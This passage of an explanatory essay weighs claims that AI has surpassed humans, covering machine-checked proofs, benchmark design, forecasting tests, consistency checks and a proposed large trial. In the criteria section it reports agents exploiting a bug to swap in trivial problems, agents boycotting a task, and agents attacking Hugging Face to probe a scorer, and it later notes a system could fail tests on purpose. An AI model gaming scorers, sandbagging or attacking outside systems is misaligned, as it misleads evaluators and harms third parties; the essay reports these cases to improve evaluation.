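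Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT then noticed how important that last step was. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the step shows the number of logic gates needed grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought a result like this for general circuits since the early 1970s but had only proved that the number grows in proportion. The argument must go beyond their methods in some way, though it may combine known tools ingeniously rather than introduce a new concept.

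These proofs weaken the case for an absolute abstraction barrier but don't refute it. The mathematicians' hesitation matters because a proof can be new without changing how anyone thinks about the subject. AI also has a poorer record on new ideas outside mathematics. In Epoch AI's test, for example, two leading models failed to match a recent training method developed by humans.

### Proofs that people don't yet understand

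Until recently, only someone who followed a proof could check it, so convincing people that a theorem was true usually meant showing them why. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

Alpöge is partly in the same position. He chose the approach, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the parts Claude worked out. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The Yang–Mills committee also said it did not claim to fully understand OpenAI's 1,147-page explanation.

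The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, and limits each person to five submissions. These rules test whether people understand the papers, so they don't measure what the AI understood.

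People's confusion isn't evidence that the machine was confused. Blind trial and error can't have produced the Riemann proof, even with Lean rejecting every mistake. If there were only two choices for each line of the short version, there would be about 10^22,878 possible texts, so Claude must have had an internal model to guide its search. Alpöge provided some of the guidance, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone.

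The evidence that these systems can explain their work is weaker. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Claude's account of the proof in ordinary language ran to about 60,000 pages. OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September with a paper and Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The matrix paper presents a circuit result that researchers had sought for half a century as only a step toward something else, though a person who understood the field would have put it in the title.

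Models do better when someone asks specifically for an explanation. Michael Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, though the guide reduces the hardest part to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Olga Holtz of Berkeley, with help from ChatGPT, wrote a six-page note on why the ceiling implies the hypothesis, but the note leaves out the proof of the ceiling.

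People can also learn from a machine's result and improve on it, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas. In the summer of 2026, Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the Riemann hypothesis without success but made a large advance on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine reached the same result in a more intuitive way and then went further, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*.

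### The same tests applied to people

People would fail many of these tests too. Go professionals taught for generations that invading a corner very early in the game was usually a mistake, but they took it up after AlphaGo and its successors kept doing it successfully. The whole profession had shared a blind spot, although a much subtler one than KataGo's. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from his laws of orbits, but nobody derived those laws from gravitation until Newton did about 70 years later. If Vafa's small model lacked understanding because it predicted orbits without finding the force, then Kepler lacked understanding in the same respect. But Kepler did find compact laws, and nobody has shown that the model did.

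Students recite definitions they can't use. In the 1990s the physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his Harvard students could state Newton's third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but when asked about a heavy truck hitting a light car, many of the same students said the truck exerts the greater force. Few people could write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, either.

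People also can't always explain how they reached an answer. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered. Claude's explanation of how it adds is wrong in a similar way. Even mathematicians rely on proofs that no one person has mastered. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred authors and more than 10,000 pages.

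A machine's success on a test is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. Teachers know how students usually misunderstand Newton's laws, so they can choose a few questions that catch most of the misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exams written for people work on a machine only if it misunderstands things in the same ways people do. KataGo's mistakes with rings and GPT-4o's mistakes with rhymes are ones that no examiner would have thought to test for.

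## What a credible claim would have to show

Exams written for people can miss the mistakes that machines make, so a high score on one doesn't show that an AI has surpassed people in general. Someone who claims that an AI has done so, or predicts that one will, can still make the claim testable by meeting nine criteria.

### Nine criteria

1. Say which of the three readings the claim is about. A warehouse of chips can out-calculate humanity without passing a single exam, so evidence for one reading doesn't support the others. In his 2017 speech, Son began with the transistors on a chip and ended with an IQ of 10,000.
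2. Use a scale that supports the wording. A multiple such as "10,000 times smarter" needs a ratio scale, and the IQ scale that Son used in 2017 isn't one.
3. Name the human side, including how many people there are, what tools they have and how long they get. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a tie on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells superforecasts, replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better.
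4. Use tasks on which a machine can outscore every person. ARC-AGI-3 caps its scores, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% shows that it matched the human standard, but not by how much it could have beaten it.
5. Check answers without relying on human judges, who can't reliably mark work they don't understand. In Peter Kirgis's study of open-ended research, the markers were the original papers' authors, who knew that AI had written the new versions.
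6. Rule out leaked answers and gaming of the score. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick, while some agents protested and organised a boycott. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in August that OpenAI agents which attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.
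7. Let outsiders choose a broad set of tasks in advance. Otherwise a developer can announce the successes and keep quiet about the failures. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, points out that earlier reports of AI solving open problems didn't say which other problems it had tried, so nobody could calculate a success rate.
8. Count the computing power and money spent. In Adamczewski's own tests, every tenfold increase in spending raised the share of problems solved by about ten percentage points. The reports he criticises also left out the average cost.
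9. Show that the lead survives unfamiliar and hostile cases. KataGo plays Go better than any professional, yet it lost to a researcher who had learned to surround its stones in a ring.

Someone making the claim can meet the first four requirements by choosing words and tests carefully. The rest require evidence, or at least a description of the test that would produce it.

### The evaluation problem

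Criteria 4, 5 and 7 are very hard to meet together. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and say that nobody has solved it. A practical test contains a limited number of tasks, while general ability means doing well at tasks outside the test. Developers can add more tasks, but each task needs a known answer or a way to check answers, and people can supply answers only up to their own level. Above that level, comparing machines with people no longer shows which of two machines is better.

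Human teams could provide a higher standard, but using them would be expensive. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Paying 30,000 experts $200,000 a year for that long would cost $60 billion for a single task.

The problem could also slow AI progress. Developers improve a system by changing it and checking whether its score rises. If the score stops tracking ability, progress may stall, or training may produce a system that is good at exploiting the scorer.

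Genewein and colleagues suggest two broad approaches. AI could write and mark the tests, though someone would still have to show that the tasks together measure general ability. Or developers could set a goal, such as scientific progress, that is so open-ended that only a system with general ability could achieve it. Feedback would then be infrequent, since it can take years to show that a new theory is right or a new medicine works.

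### Proofs and unsolved problems

Machine-checked proofs come closest to meeting criterion 5, because software such as Lean accepts any valid proof, even one that no person could follow. Adamczewski's benchmark, built for Epoch AI, uses 492 unsolved conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture, so the benchmark can include conjectures that are false. The model works in a sealed software environment, and a separate environment checks the proof against its own copy of the conjecture so that the model can't change the question.

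Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 with a spending limit of $50 each, at an average of about $10 per solution. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random hundred with a limit of $200. But an unsolved conjecture isn't necessarily hard. For 47% of these, the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequence, so few mathematicians had probably tried. Famous problems are much better evidence of the limits of human ability, but there are too few of them for a large test.

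Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no such primes exist. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that three false statements in a library of formal statistics survived several rounds of checking by AI, until a person constructed counterexamples. Software engineers have long had the same difficulty. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its specification extensively before it matched what they wanted, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026).

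A written explanation may be wrong even when the formal proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put it into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted a proof that differed from the user's argument.

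The mismatches they found between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code are similar. One estimate in the paper needs bounds on four more derivatives of a function than it delivers, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more. The main theorem doesn't depend on the paper's version, so this hardly weakens the evidence that the model solved the problem, but passing Lean's check doesn't establish that the model's explanation is correct.

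Other collections accept more kinds of answer, but their checks are less strict. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, 113 mostly unsolved problems with programs that check proposed answers. Adamczewski notes that for some problems the program only compares a formula with a very precise number, so a match is strong evidence but not a proof. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics and gives credit for partial progress, which takes judgement that a proof checker can't provide. High scores on all these collections would not show that an AI could run a company.

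### Forecasts

Forecasting future events provides a test outside mathematics. Forecasts can be scored without anyone judging the reasoning, and the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

AI now seems to forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That result is more convincing than the ForecastBench result because the people and AIs competed at the same time.

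A forecaster can also do well by copying the market price. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives models the current price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

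For Reading C, the market price is a better benchmark than any single forecaster, because it combines the judgements of everyone willing to bet. Some developers have made money betting against it. The company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September, and a developer at another firm turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But a few gamblers in any large group will do extremely well by luck, so such returns are weak evidence of skill unless someone picked the gambler in advance.

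Forecasting accuracy also has a limit. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, so a perfect forecaster might be only slightly more accurate than a good one. Governments often want answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they adopted a policy, but nobody can score the answer if they don't adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts thought it still trailed the top superforecasters on them.

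### Contests and generated tasks

AI systems can also compete directly, as chess engines do. No judge has to pick the winner, and the test gets harder as the systems improve. But a win shows only that one system is better than another at that game. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, which never exposed its weakness with rings of stones. And if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single rating for each system can predict all three results. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody knows what a superhuman test of cooperation would look like.

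One AI could set problems for another when the problems are much easier to write than to answer. For instance, it can multiply two large prime numbers and have the other recover them from the product, but it can't test the drafting of a peace treaty this way.

SuperARC, which Genewein and colleagues discuss as a possible model for such tests, generates tasks at graded levels of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The system being tested must find compact descriptions of patterns and predict how they continue. The digits 01 repeated a thousand times have a very short description, while the results of a thousand coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. The designers can keep raising the complexity, so the tasks can go beyond what humans can solve.

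Complexity and difficulty are different. A short encryption program can produce digits that no known method can predict, while a long list of unrelated facts is complex but easy to look up. A very high score would show great skill at finding patterns, but a claim that the skill carries over to medicine or politics would need separate evidence.

### Consistency checks

Even when nobody knows the right answer, it may be possible to show that a machine's answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Rotating a board without pawns or castling does not change who should win, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than half a point, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. Letting Leela search eight times as much removed most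 of these failures but not all. A program that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4 gave an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. Both models are long out of date, so the method matters more here than the rates.

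A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that the answers are right. For example, a forecaster who says 50% to everything will never contradict themselves about an event and its opposite, but their forecasts are useless.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a gambler could earn from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, someone can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, pay out at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. More consistent models were more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a forecaster to pass particular checks, it got no better at other checks or at forecasting. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign only as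 long as developers don't train models to avoid it. The researchers have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled in 2028, which will show how well the method works over several years.

### A test of Reading C

A large trial could combine several of these methods. One version might work like this:

- Science academies and professional bodies choose 20 fields, from mathematics and computer security to drug design and negotiation, and four unsolved tasks in each. They seal the list before anyone picks the machine. After its developer has frozen the machine, a hostile team studies it for three months and writes a fifth task for each field, aimed at its weaknesses. That makes 100 tasks, and five per field is also the minimum that Chojecki sets for a fair test.
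- A team of 200 specialists gets a year for each task, with any tools except general-purpose AI. At $200,000 per person, each team costs $40 million.
- The machine gets a tenth of the time, about five weeks, and at most $40 million per task, without human help. The clock stops for either side while it waits for an experiment.
- A proof checker, a laboratory measurement, a later event or a direct contest decides each task, under rules published beforehand. The machine either wins a task or it doesn't, so an enormous lead in one field can't make up for losses in another.
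- The machine passes if it wins at least 90 tasks, including at least three in every field and 15 of the 20 hostile ones. Fewer than 70 wins, or none at all in some field, would count against the claim. Anything in between would leave it open.

If the results were independent, a machine able to win only 80% of such tasks would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 90 by luck.

Passing would show that the machine could beat 200 people, which is far short of eight billion. The organisers could therefore give five of the tasks to teams of 2,000 as well. If the larger teams did hardly any better, adding more people would probably not help much on tasks of that kind. They could also give another 20 tasks to extra teams of 200 with AI models a year older than the machine, because people trying to stop a dangerous system would have tools like these.

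The human side would then cost $6.8 billion and the machine side up to $4 billion, together about 1% of what companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. The trial would still leave out work that takes decades, such as building a stable government. Organisers could also use each set of tasks only once, since developers might train later models on the answers.

### Marking the predictions

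No forecast can come with results from the future. In the table, a prediction therefore meets criteria 5 to 9 if the speaker described a suitable way to test it:

| Criterion | Kurzweil: a billion times all human intelligence by 2045 | Son: 10,000 times smarter than people by 2035 | Musk: smarter than everyone combined by 2030 or 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Mostly: A, though he calls it intelligence | No: moves between A and B | Partly: sounds like C |
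| 2. Scale | Yes: calculations per second | No: no unit | Yes: claims a lead, not a multiple |
| 3. Human side | Yes: ten billion brains | No: changes between speeches | Partly: everyone, but no tools or time |
| 4. No human ceiling | Yes | No task named | No task named |
| 5. Checking | Partly: chips can be counted, brains only estimated | No | No |
| 6. Leaks and gaming | Doesn't apply to hardware | No | No |
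| 7. Breadth | Doesn't apply to hardware | Partly: once mentioned 70 to 80% of fields, unnamed | No |
| 8. Cost | Yes: prices and yearly spending | No | No |
| 9. Hostile cases | Doesn't apply to hardware | No | No |

Kurzweil's prediction is the most extreme of the three and by far the best specified. Because he gave prices and dates, we can check it, and computing has become cheaper much more slowly than his prediction required. He gets good marks for a prediction about hardware, but if he meant intelligence in any other sense, the three entries marked "doesn't apply" become failures.

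Musk's prediction would be easier to make testable than Son's. Musk would have to name the tasks, the tools and time people would be allowed, and a way to decide whether the machines or the people won. Son would first have to choose a unit for measuring intelligence, such as speed on a published list of tasks.

A prediction that scores poorly may still come true. But when 2031 or 2035 arrives, Musk and Son will be able to say they were right almost no matter what has happened.

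### Whether strict standards would cause dangerous delay

People worried about AI could object that such criteria would stop anyone from recognising a dangerous system in time. The trial would take well over a year to prepare and run. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, so the system tested would be outdated by the time the result came out. A system could also fail the trial and still be dangerous, if it beat every team at computer security but lost at drug design, or if it failed on purpose.

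*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments neglect some risks when they demand too much evidence before regulating, and that industries used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

Justifying a precaution requires less evidence than supporting a claim about measured intelligence. A $1 billion safeguard that would prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, but a 0.1% chance that AI has surpassed humanity would not justify reporting that it has.

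AI companies already apply different standards of this kind. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for a model unless tests have shown that it is far enough below a danger threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse for weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but could not rule it out.

Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures are more likely to be counterproductive, but waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm could be severe. More disruptive measures should therefore require stronger evidence. A surprising result in a single field could justify tighter security and closer monitoring, which cause relatively little disruption and are fairly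 easy to reverse. A pause of several years would need much stronger evidence, though not as strong as a pass in the full trial.
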